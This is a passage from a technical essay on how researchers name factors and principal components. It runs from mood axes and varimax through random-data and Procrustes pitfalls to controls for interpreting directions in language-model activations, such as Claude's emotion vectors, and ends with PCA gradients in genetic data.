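| Unhappy | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
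| Afraid | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Tense | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.49 |
| Sum of squares | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

All three pairs fit the data equally well. For "tense" and "at ease", each pair implies a correlation of −0.40, while the correlation in the data is −0.34. The squared loadings sum to 4.5 for the first two pairs and 4.4 for the third, a difference that comes from rounding.

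Factor 1, the axis that explains the most variance, lies roughly 20 degrees from valence and 25 degrees from energetic arousal, so it matches neither set of named axes. A researcher who saw only its loadings, with "lively", "energetic" and "happy" at one end and "tired", "sleepy" and "unhappy" at the other, could defend either name.

Simple structure favours the middle pair, in which seven of the ten adjectives have a loading of 0.1 or less on one axis, while none do in the valence and arousal columns. But this result depends partly on the list of adjectives. Four of the ten are about energy or tiredness and four are about tension or calm, which leaves only "happy" and "unhappy" to represent plain pleasantness. Rafaeli and Revelle found a similar imbalance in a questionnaire of 70 mood words, with many words in some parts of the plane and few in others, so they removed three words and added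 five. They argue that circles depend partly on which words researchers select, and the same holds for clusters.

### Reasons from outside the plane

Both sets of axes fit the data equally well, so each side has looked for other evidence. In *Structural Convergence of Mood and Personality*, Meyer and Shack (1989) analysed mood and personality questionnaires together. They found that extraversion shared a dimension with positive affect, and neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel distress) shared one with negative affect.

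This gives the diagonal axes limited support. Suppose extraversion correlates at 0.40 with positive affect and at zero with negative affect. It must then correlate at 0.28 with both valence and arousal. Both pairs of axes predict extraversion equally well, and the diagonal pair only describes the relationship more simply. A different outcome might correlate with valence but not arousal, which would favour the valence and arousal axes.

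The argument from biology could be stronger, because a biological system that can vary on its own would be a reason to draw an axis along it. *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (Watson, Wiese and colleagues, 1999) argues that positive and negative activation are the subjective side of two such systems, one for approaching things and one for withdrawing from them. The paper uses this idea to explain patterns in daily rhythms, sleep and mood disorders. Rafaeli and Revelle cite several reviews of the biology that support separate systems, as well as dissenting work by Wendy Heller.

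The case for valence rests largely on how people understand and report feelings. Russell cited studies in which people judged faces, voices and words, and pleasantness repeatedly emerged as a dimension. Another argument is that valence has true opposites at its two ends. Watson and colleagues concede that pleasantness is the only fully bipolar dimension in the plane, and Russell and Carroll note that Watson and Tellegen also endorsed a bipolar valence dimension.

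Rafaeli and Revelle dispute that "happy" and "sad" are opposites. In answers from 3,896 students, the two words correlated at only −0.23, and 15 other words had stronger negative correlations with "happy". Their factor analysis put "happy" and "sad" 120 degrees apart, not the 180 degrees that would make them opposite ends of one axis. Russell and Carroll had attributed such weak correlations to the answer scales, which produce lopsided scores when few people report a feeling. Rafaeli and Revelle replied with simulations in which factor analysis recovered the right structure from lopsided scores.

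They also ran two experiments in which students watched one of four film clips. In the first, students who saw part of the horror film *Halloween* reported less happiness and more tension than students who saw a clip of grazing animals, but almost the same sadness. No single shift within the plane can produce this pattern. A shift that leaves sadness unchanged must run at right angles to "sad", and given where the words lie, it would raise or lower happiness and tension together. Two dimensions, whatever their names, were therefore not enough to describe the film's effect on mood.

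By 2006, leading figures on both sides had come to see the choice of axes as up to the individual researcher. Rafaeli and Revelle accept that the two sets of axes define the same space, but reject the shared view that happiness and sadness are opposites. People could test that view without choosing between the two sets of axes.

### Why a circle leaves the choice open

In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser turned simple structure into a formula, varimax, which remains the most popular way to choose a rotation. It looks for axes on which the squared loadings vary as much as possible, so that each loading is either large or close to zero. For a table U of n rows and k columns, with columns of equal length at right angles to each other, varimax looks for the rotation R that maximises

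v(R) = (1/n) Σ [UR]⁴ − a constant

where the sum runs over every entry of the rotated table. Fourth powers reward extremes. A word with loadings of 1 and 0 contributes 1, while a word with loadings of 0.71 and 0.71 contributes only 0.5.

If Russell's eight concepts are spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, and the axes are valence and arousal, the four concepts on an axis contribute 1 each and the four on the diagonals contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 6. Turning the axes 45 degrees swaps the two groups, and the total is still 6. At 22.5 degrees every concept contributes 0.75, which again adds up to 6, so the varimax criterion does not distinguish between these axes.

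Thurstone knew of this case. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his advice to plot every pair of factors before interpreting them. The plot of a trustworthy solution shows two "radial streaks" of points running out from the origin along the axes, many points near the origin, and few elsewhere. He wrote that a figure with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

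Real mood words are spaced less evenly around the circle than Russell's eight concepts. Watson and colleagues conclude that the data fall somewhere between simple structure and a true circle. Varimax would then score one set of axes slightly higher than the other, but a different selection of words could reverse the order.

### When the data do favour some axes

Statisticians long treated the choice of rotation as subjective because T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well if the factors follow a normal distribution. Rohe and Zeng argue that later textbooks drew too broad a conclusion from this result. A theorem by James Clerk Maxwell shows that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent scores look the same from every angle. If the factors are independent but not normal, the cloud of points looks different from different angles,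 and those differences can reveal the axes.

Varimax can find them when the scores are heavy-tailed, which means that most are near zero and a few are very large. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose k independent factors each have variance 1 and kurtosis κ. Along a direction of length 1 with weights a₁ to aₖ, the average fourth power of the scores is

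3 + (κ − 3)(a₁⁴ + … + aₖ⁴)

For two factors, the sum of the fourth powers in brackets is 1 on a true axis and 0.5 halfway between the two. Varimax adds up the result over both axes and picks the rotation with the highest total:

| Scores on each factor | Kurtosis | Total on the true axes | Total after 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Zero for nine people in ten, large for the tenth | 10 | 20 | 13 |
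| Spread evenly over an interval | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With normal scores, varimax can't distinguish the true axes from any others. With sparse scores, it finds the true axes. In the last row, the scores have lighter tails than a normal distribution, and varimax picks the axes farthest from the true ones. Rohe and Zeng therefore assume heavy tails, and they prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has them. Looking for Thurstone's streaks is a visual check for heavy tails.

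Their example is a table of which words appear in 300,000 New York Times articles. Plots of eight leading principal components show streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotates the axes to line up with the streaks. Such streaks make sense for news, since most articles have nothing to do with any given topic.

*Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023), which adopts the same assumptions, still describes a "long-standing controversy" over what varimax means. The factors must be independent, but varimax returns an answer even when they are not. It also needs a lot of data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for a fixed kurtosis, the number of rows must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of factors. This result gives a growth rate, not an exact threshold, but it is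 a warning for small tables. A table with 171 emotion words as rows and 50 components has far fewer rows than the square of the number of components, which is 2,500.

Mood reports might contain some usable structure of this kind. In Rafaeli and Revelle's data, few students reported feeling afraid or scared, so the scores for those words were very lopsided. A rotation based on that lopsidedness could favour an axis for fear and tension. But the students were under no particular stress, and Rafaeli and Revelle expect the lopsidedness to shrink in people under stress. The resulting axes might then reflect the students' low stress more than the structure of mood.

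### The case against simple structure

In *Factor Analysis*, Ertel (2013) rejects the criterion of simple structure as a mistake that has misled psychologists since Thurstone. He argues that most behaviour has several causes at once, so a good solution should let each variable load on as many factors as the data suggest. In a foreword to the book, Paul Barrett adds that researchers usually discard variables with large loadings on two factors, which makes the remaining data look simpler than the subject is.

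Ertel's alternative, varimin, spreads each variable over several factors, the opposite of varimax. To name a factor, he compares two variables whose loadings are very different on that factor and similar on all the others. He borrowed the idea from linguists, who compare words that differ in a single sound.

Mood is a good example for his argument. Excitement may be pleasure combined with arousal, in which case it should load on both, and a method that gives it its own axis hides this. But varimin also assumes its answer, since it would spread variables over several factors even if each had a single cause. Rohe and Zeng's approach can at least be checked, because the streaks may be absent.

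Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, count varimax among the poor choices researchers routinely make. Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, so it cannot represent correlated factors, such as verbal and spatial ability.

### A test for preferred directions in CLIP

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) turned Rohe and Zeng's idea into a test for neural networks. CLIP converts images and captions into points, called embeddings, in a shared space. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the embeddings have no preferred directions. Formally, their probability density f satisfies f(x) = f(xR) for every point x and every rotation R.

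The test begins with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table of embeddings, a calculation closely related to PCA. It gives each image a score on each component, scaled so that every component has the same variance. Without this scaling, a cloud of points that was longer in one direction would appear to have preferred axes. Zhao and colleagues drop the first component, which mostly captures the average embedding. They then measure how far the kurtosis of the remaining components is, on average, from that of a normal distribution, and find the highest varimax value that any rotation of those components can reach.

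To see what these numbers would be by chance, they apply a separate random rotation to each image's row of scores. This keeps each row's length but destroys any direction the images share. They repeat this many times and compare the real values with those from the rotated scores.

For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, both numbers were far outside the scrambled range. The test found no evidence of preferred directions for images of pure noise that had gone through CLIP (p = 0.62 and 0.81) or for random numbers that had not (p = 0.55 and 0.60). Since the noise images passed through the same network as the photographs, the structure must depend on the images as well as on CLIP. Some of it may come from ImageNet's sharply distinct classes of object.

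Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the cloud of points has some shape, but it does not prove that the varimax axes are the right ones. The test would also reject the null hypothesis for two overlapping clusters of normally distributed points.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the axes before and after rotation. For each axis, they took the nine images with the highest scores and found the captions that matched the axis best. The top images on one rotated axis showed butterflies feeding on flowers, and those on another showed screws and similar objects. The raw axes mixed furniture with animals, and screws with knitwear. This is because a raw component points wherever the variance is greatest, which is often between several streaks, so its highest scores come from more than one of them. A rotated axis runs along a single streak, so its top images share a subject. However, the comparison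 rests on two examples, one of which the researchers chose by hand to show the method at its best.

They also removed the axes that seemed to represent backgrounds and had CLIP classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. On a set of celebrity faces, the same procedure raised it only from 74.2% to 75.1%. These results suggest that some labels are useful, but they did not test removing raw components, so the results cannot show that rotation made the difference.

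### Does a network prefer any axes?

The CLIP test looks only at the cloud of points. The network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, might favour certain axes for reasons of their own. In many places they do not. If a layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix of weights W, then rotating the activation and undoing the rotation in the weights changes nothing:

(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the kinds of training used for CLIP and language models determine the embeddings only up to an unknown linear map. Such a map can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Two networks that make identical predictions could therefore have different directions of greatest variance, and a researcher could give their first principal components different names.

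The choice of axes matters where a network treats each coordinate separately. For example, many layers set negative numbers to zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The two results differ, so the individual coordinates, or neurons, are special axes at that point in the network. This doesn't make principal components special, because they are usually mixtures of many neurons.

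Directions in a trained network are still not arbitrary. Once training has fixed the weights, the next layer responds strongly to some directions and weakly to others, and researchers can measure this. But they cannot read the network's preferred axes from the activations alone. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study when such data determine a unique set of concepts in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. In one of their examples, the concepts c are independent and normally distributed, and the activations are Gc for some matrix G. Rotating the concepts leaves the activations' covariance matrix, GGᵀ, unchanged, so no amount of activation data could distinguish the original concepts from the rotated ones.

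Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by assuming that few concepts are active at once, but that assumption does not always lead to a single set of features. Squires and Ravikumar cite experiments in which the same autoencoder, trained on the same data from different random starting points, found very different features. They point out that this also affects steering, since changing what appears to be the same concept can change the activations in different ways.

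## Named factors in random data and in data with a known answer

Nobody knows the true dimensions of intelligence or mood, so nobody can count how often psychologists have misnamed a factor. Researchers have tested the naming step on objects whose dimensions they already knew, such as boxes, and on random numbers, for which every name is wrong.

### Boxes and metal blocks

Thurstone's box problem is the classic example of factor analysis finding a known answer. He analysed measurements that all depended on the length, width and height of boxes, and rotation recovered those three dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum note that he let the factors correlate, because a tall box is more likely than a short one to be thick and wide.

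*Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a failed analysis by an invented analyst, Tom Swift, who knows factor analysis but no geometry or metallurgy. Swift receives 63 rectangular metal blocks, seven of each of nine metals, and his staff take 11 measurements of every block. Thickness and width are random whole numbers from 1 to 4, length is a random whole number from 1 to 6, and no block is thicker than it is wide or wider than it is long. Five of the measurements (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six.

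Swift runs a PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, and rotates them while keeping them at right angles. He gets three components that account for 90.7% of the variance and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. He has trouble with compactness because it combines thickness, width, volume, weight, surface area and edge length.

Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's choices for this result. They repeated his analysis on a reconstruction of his data and got nearly the same three components. Swift had dropped a fourth component because its eigenvalue, 0.55, was below his cutoff. He had also required the components to be uncorrelated, which was wrong for these blocks because the rule for generating them makes thickness and width correlate at about 0.60. Preacher and MacCallum then used factor analysis, kept four factors and let them correlate, which allows loadings above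 1.

| Measurement | Swift's name | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | compactness | 1.06 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Width | compactness | 0.03 | 1.02 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length | shortness | −0.05 | −0.08 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Volume | compactness | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Surface area | compactness | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Cross-sectional area | shortness | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
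| Edge length | compactness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.02 |
| Internal diagonal | shortness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Weight | compactness | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Density | intensity | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Cost per pound | intensity | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

The first three factors are clearly thickness, width and length. Density and cost per pound still share a factor, which Armstrong had counted as a failure. Preacher and MacCallum reply that a common factor needs at least two measurements, and only one measurement concerned cost. The link between density and cost also depends on which metals were in the shipment. Gold is dense and expensive, while aluminium and magnesium are light and cheap, but a different set of nine metals might have separated density from cost.

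This fixes the statistical problems but only part of the naming problem. Preacher and MacCallum preferred four factors to five partly because four were easier to interpret, and they already knew that blocks have a thickness, a width and a length. Armstrong had also tried four components and got thickness, intensity, length and width. He complained that Swift, with no theory, would have had no reason to prefer them to compactness, intensity and shortness.

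Armstrong then had Swift add further properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point. Swift named the five new components impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Two of these make physical sense, although Armstrong offers them as examples of "strange bedfellows". "Cohesiveness" combines tensile strength, stiffness, hardness, melting point and boiling point, which all tend to be higher in metals whose atoms bond more strongly. "Transference" contrasts electrical resistance with reflectivity, and metals that conduct well also tend to reflect well, because free electrons are responsible for both. Swift had found real regularities but lacked the knowledge to recognise them, so an odd name is poor evidence that a component is meaningless.

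### Nine factors from random numbers

A plausible name is weak evidence that a factor is meaningful. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) presented what looked like a study in which 50 employees rated their supervisors on 20 traits. They ran a principal components analysis, kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1 and rotated the result. Nine factors accounted for 71% of the variance, and they were easy to name. "Social leadership" had loadings of 0.72 for warm, 0.71 for active, 0.64 for enthusiastic and 0.55 for ambitious. Another factor, which they named "docility", had loadings of 0.69 for patient, 0.59 for shallow and −0.53 for aggressive. Armstrong and Soelberg also recalled published studies that supported the solution.

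The ratings were random numbers from a printed table, and the two researchers assigned the trait names arbitrarily before the analysis. They ran the analysis only once, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts.

The eigenvalue rule explains why random numbers produced so many factors. If 20 traits are unrelated and the sample is unlimited, every eigenvalue equals 1. In a small sample some traits correlate by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. The rule keeps the ones that chance has pushed up. For n rows and p unrelated variables, the largest eigenvalue comes to roughly

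(1 + √(p/n))²

With 50 raters and 20 traits this is about 2.7, so a component of pure noise can hold some 13% of the variance.

Armstrong and Soelberg also checked 46 factor-analytic papers from six journals. Thirty gave no measure of reliability (whether the factors would appear again in new data), and 21 gave no measure of either reliability or validity. Several reported results no more impressive than the random ones. Armstrong and Soelberg recommended that researchers split the sample and compare the factors from each half, write down the expected factors in advance, or run the same analysis on random data of the same size.

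In 1965, the psychologist John Horn had already turned the comparison with random data into a method, now called parallel analysis. The researcher generates many random tables the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the real components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. John McArdle reports in Psychometrika that in Horn's own example, with 297 people and 65 measures of ability, the eigenvalue rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9. Preacher and MacCallum used a version of parallel analysis to arrive at four factors for the metal blocks. They also applied it to 24 mental tests taken by 145 pupils, where it drops the fifth component, which the eigenvalue rule keeps because its eigenvalue is 1.014.

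Parallel analysis would have protected Armstrong and Soelberg's imaginary readers from interpreting noise, but the leading components of a language model pass it easily. In a table the size of Hollowell's, with 171 emotion vectors in 4,608 dimensions, PC1 would explain about 0.8% of the variance if the data were only noise of equal size in every dimension. Hollowell's PC1 explains 26.7%. It is certainly not noise of this kind, but the comparison doesn't show whether its right name is valence, enthusiasm or something no human has a word for.

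### Rotating towards a hypothesis

Writing down the expected factors in advance should make a name more credible, unless the analysis then forces the data to agree. Procrustes rotation can do this. Its name comes from the bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests, or cut off their legs, to make them fit his bed. The researcher writes a target table H, usually with a 1 wherever the theory expects a test to load on a factor and a 0 everywhere else. If L holds the loadings of p tests on k factors, the method looks for the transformation T that minimises

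‖LT − H‖²

When the factors may correlate, this is a separate regression for each column of H, which fits p numbers with k coefficients. Even if a column is chosen at random, the regression reproduces on average a fraction k/p of its squared length.

Suppose 30 tests have 10 uncorrelated factors, which together account for 60% of the variance in equal shares. A researcher picks three tests at random and hypothesizes that they measure the same ability. Procrustes rotation will still find a factor on which the three load at about 0.45 on average. The loadings of the other 27 tests will scatter around zero, with a typical size of 0.2. Many researchers treat any loading above 0.3 as meaningful, so the hypothesis looks confirmed. Keeping more factors makes the false result look cleaner. With 15 factors, the three tests still load at about 0.45, but the typical size of the other loadings falls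 to about 0.14.

This problem undermined much of the evidence for a famous theory of intelligence. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford rejected g and classified abilities by the mental operation involved, the kind of content and the form of the result. The operations included memory and what he called divergent production, which *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* defines as generating many solutions to a problem with no single correct answer. The best-known version of the scheme had 120 separate abilities, and Guilford supported it by rotating factors towards the pattern it predicted.

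In 1973 Horn and J. R. Knapp drew hypotheses at random and rotated factors towards them instead of towards Guilford's theory. The random hypotheses received much the same support as the theory had. Guilford objected, and they replied in *Thirty wrongs do not make a right*. Even many supporting studies add little evidence for a theory if their procedure would have supported almost any theory.

Horn and Knapp's result removed support for Guilford's theory but did not show it to be false. Testing the theory required a method whose results could contradict it. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) applied such a method to seven of Guilford's own data sets, checking how well each model reproduced the correlations between tests. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. A version of Guilford's model with correlated factors fitted better than the rival model in the study.

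Fitting a direction in a network's activations to human ratings uses the same arithmetic as computing one column of a Procrustes rotation, so a good fit to the same data carries the same risk.

### What people see in random directions

Armstrong and Soelberg named factors from columns with names, but researchers who study language models usually name a direction by reading the texts at one end of it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable this method is. They passed 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and recorded one activation of 768 numbers from the final layer for each sentence. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

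The study began with single neurons. In the Quora collection, the sentences with the highest values on neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences for the same neuron described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one collection could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the others.

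Bolukbasi and colleagues then ran a blind test. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded whether they saw a pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
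| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 88% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 100% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 52% |

The samples are small, and the approximate 95% intervals for the figures in the third column are 61–91%, 66–91% and 6–31%. The data are enough to show that annotators see more patterns along a direction than in random sentences, but there is no sign that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in half the sets of random sentences (last column), which matters for everyday research because often a single person reads the list. Annotators also differed a great deal. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

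Imagination explains only part of the effect. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to be near each other and share a subject. That subject may belong to just one cluster at the edge of the data, without increasing steadily along the direction. Each collection of texts has its own clusters, and a neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

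A few unusual sentences can also dominate the ends of many directions. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences did not end the illusion, so outliers were not the only cause.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test principal components. A component has an advantage over a random direction because, by construction, the texts differ a lot along it. But if a researcher names it from its most extreme texts in one collection, the name is open to the same error. Researchers can check the name with little work by repeating the reading on a different collection and by looking at texts from the middle of the component as well as its ends.

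### Dead salmon and untrained networks

A comparison with random directions in BERT still uses a trained network. A more drastic comparison replaces the network's weights with random numbers, removing everything it learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper runs an analogous experiment on a BERT with random weights. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, runs a PCA at every layer, and correlates each component with whether the review was positive. Some components pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

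With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is significant at the 5% level. If a researcher checks 20 components at each of 12 layers and none is related to sentiment, about 12 of the 240 will still reach significance by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes these results, as stated in the paper. The same correction is needed whenever someone compares many components with many rating scales and reports the best match.

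Other results on random networks are too strong for this correction to remove. The paper trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off the activations, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. The paper then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights and computed

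p = (1 + the number of random copies that did at least as well) / (100 + 1)

This test did not distinguish any layer of the trained network from the random copies, although the gap between them widened in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers.

A probe can predict sentiment from the activations of a network with random weights because each word still gets its own list of numbers, and the activations carry traces of which words a text contains. The probe can learn that texts with "awful" in them tend to be negative. This information comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned. The test therefore shows that the probe's success was no evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment, though it does not show that BERT ignores sentiment.

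In a third experiment, the paper kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and randomised all the later layers. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. The paper then tried to predict the locations of places from the activations on their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%, and those after the trained layers for somewhat more than the random ones. Most of the location information was therefore already in the embeddings, where training had put it, before the later layers processed the names.

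Claude's emotion vectors should be checked this way too, because each is an average over 1,200 stories. Stories about joy will share more words with stories about delight than with stories about panic. In a network with random weights, an average over so many stories would largely reflect how often each word occurs, and PCA on those averages could well put pleasant emotions at one end and unpleasant ones at the other. Calling that component "valence" would accurately describe the stories. To attribute valence to the trained network, researchers would have to show that it separates the emotions better than a random network does, or that it separates them in texts with no emotional vocabulary.

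Automatic naming has the same problem. When a language model writes the label for a feature, researchers often score the label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Heap and colleagues in which these scores were high even for random structure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a related result by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good description score shows that the words fit the examples, but it is weak evidence that training produced the feature or that the autoencoder found a direction the network uses.

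### Choosing the right comparison

Each control answers a different question about a component, and passing one says little about the others.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | The component is no larger than noise would produce |
| Random directions in the same network | Any direction would have looked as meaningful |
| The same analysis on an untrained network | The pattern comes from the texts or the architecture |
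| Names given blind | The annotator would have seen a pattern in anything |
| Names written down before inspection | The name was chosen to fit the result |

The dead salmon paper recommends randomly rotating the activations as a general control, but this control cannot test a PCA name. If Q is the rotation, PCA on the rotated table XQ returns the direction Qᵀw in place of w. The two rotations cancel, so the scores do not change. The same words appear at the same ends, and the component explains the same share of variance. The control is useful for claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes neurons together.

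Blind naming is easy to add to a PCA. A researcher can mix the two ends of the real components with the two ends of random directions and with random pairs of word lists, then ask people who don't know which is which to name them. Names given in advance need more care, as the case of Guilford shows. The prediction has to be specific enough that the data could contradict it, and the analysis must not rotate the axes to fit it. An example is the prediction that the first unrotated component will have ten specified words in its top quarter.

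The comparison with random directions is the hardest to interpret. The random directions reflected something real about how BERT arranges sentences, since the same annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So even if annotators find random directions as meaningful as neurons, they aren't necessarily imagining the meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions that kept their meaning across all four collections. They sorted the sentences into five equal groups by their value on a neuron and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. For 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups, in the same direction in all four collections. If the order of the groups were random, that would happen about once in 100 million pairs. The words that showed this pattern most often were common ones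 like "can", "is" and "that", which would make uninformative names.

So a random direction in a trained network is a demanding baseline, and it is demanding because the network has real structure. The emotion vectors make this concrete. If PCA gives components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and a random direction has weights w₁, w₂ and so on along them, its scores correlate with those of PC1 at

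r = w₁√λ₁ / √(w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + …)

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, PC1 holds 26% of the variance, so the typical size of the correlation between PC1 and a random direction through the emotion vectors is a little under 0.4. PC1 correlates with human valence ratings at 0.81. By a rough calculation, a typical random direction would therefore correlate with valence at about 0.3. With 45 rated words, any correlation above 0.29 is significant at the usual 5% level, so around half of all random directions would pass as "valence directions".

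PC1's correlation of 0.81 is far above what a random direction would normally reach. A correlation of 0.35 for a later component would not stand out from those of random directions, even with a respectable p-value. However, this comparison cannot show whether valence or a closely related concept such as enthusiasm is the better name for PC1, because PC1 could correlate with both much more strongly than random directions do.

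## Gene maps and the arch effect: components that follow from smooth data

Parallel analysis compares a component with noise in which rows are no more similar to their neighbours than to any other row. Many real tables are smooth, meaning that neighbouring rows are similar. People in neighbouring regions have similar genes, and a network's activations usually change only a little from one layer to the next. On smooth data, PCA produces gradients and waves that are easy to mistake for the effects of separate causes. Geneticists long disputed whether they had made this mistake by attributing such patterns to ancient migrations.

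### Maps of ancient migrations

In 1978 the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began publishing maps of the principal components of human genes. In their data, each row was a population and each column was the frequency of one genetic variant. They computed every population's score on a component and used the scores to shade a map. In Europe, PC1 scores formed a gradient from the Near East to the north-west, which they attributed to early farmers who spread from the Near East and mixed with hunter-gatherers. They linked later components to other migrations.

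Thirty years later, Novembre and Stephens, in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, simulated a square habitat of 31 by 31 populations. Individuals moved only between neighbouring populations, at the same constant rate everywhere, and no group expanded or travelled far. When PCA was run on 225 of these populations, PC1 was still a gradient across the map and PC2 a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was usually shaped like a saddle and PC4 like a mound or a bowl.

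The angle of the first gradient varied across ten runs of the simulation, because each direction in a square is equivalent to the one at right angles to it. In four runs, the gradient lay between north-west and south-east. Someone looking at those four maps might have inferred the same migration from each, although the histories were independent.

The gradients in Cavalli-Sforza's maps are real, since genetic differences in Europe do follow geography. The simulations showed that these gradients are not enough to infer migrations, but they did not show that the migrations never happened. DNA from ancient skeletons has since confirmed that farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe. Even when a population did expand, the gradient may not point along its route. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* reports that François and colleagues simulated the spread of farmers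 across Europe and often found PC gradients perpendicular to the direction of travel. They explained this by "allele surfing", in which variants carried by chance by the few people at the front of an expansion become common in the areas they settle. Different stretches of the front then become strongly different from each other.

### Why smooth data give cosines

The scores on a component depend only on how similar the rows are to each other. For a centred table X, a component's direction w is an eigenvector of XᵀX, with some eigenvalue μ, so its scores s = Xw satisfy

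XXᵀs = X(XᵀXw) = μXw = μs

The scores are therefore an eigenvector of XXᵀ. The entry of XXᵀ for rows i and j is the dot product of those two rows, which measures their similarity.

Now suppose the rows lie at equal intervals along a line, and the similarity of two rows is c(h), where h is the number of steps between them. Try a cosine wave as the solution, with sᵢ = cos(αi). The two rows that lie h steps to either side of row i together contribute

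c(h)[cos(α(i − h)) + cos(α(i + h))] = 2c(h)cos(αh) × cos(αi)

This is row i's own score multiplied by a number that is the same for every row. Adding up all the distances gives

μ = c(0) + 2c(1)cos(α) + 2c(2)cos(2α) + …

So a cosine wave solves the equation everywhere except near the ends of the line, where rows lack neighbours on one side. The ends determine which waves are solutions. If t runs from 0 at one end of the line to π at the other, these are approximately cos t, cos 2t, cos 3t and so on. Centring removes the constant solution.

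When similarity falls smoothly with distance, slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, because cos(αh) stays close to 1 over the short distances at which c(h) is large. PC1 is then close to cos t, which falls steadily from one end of the line to the other. PC2 is close to cos 2t, which is high at both ends and low in the middle. A school identity connects the two:

cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1

PC2 is therefore a quadratic function of PC1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Ecologists call this the arch effect, and other fields call it the horseshoe or Guttman effect.

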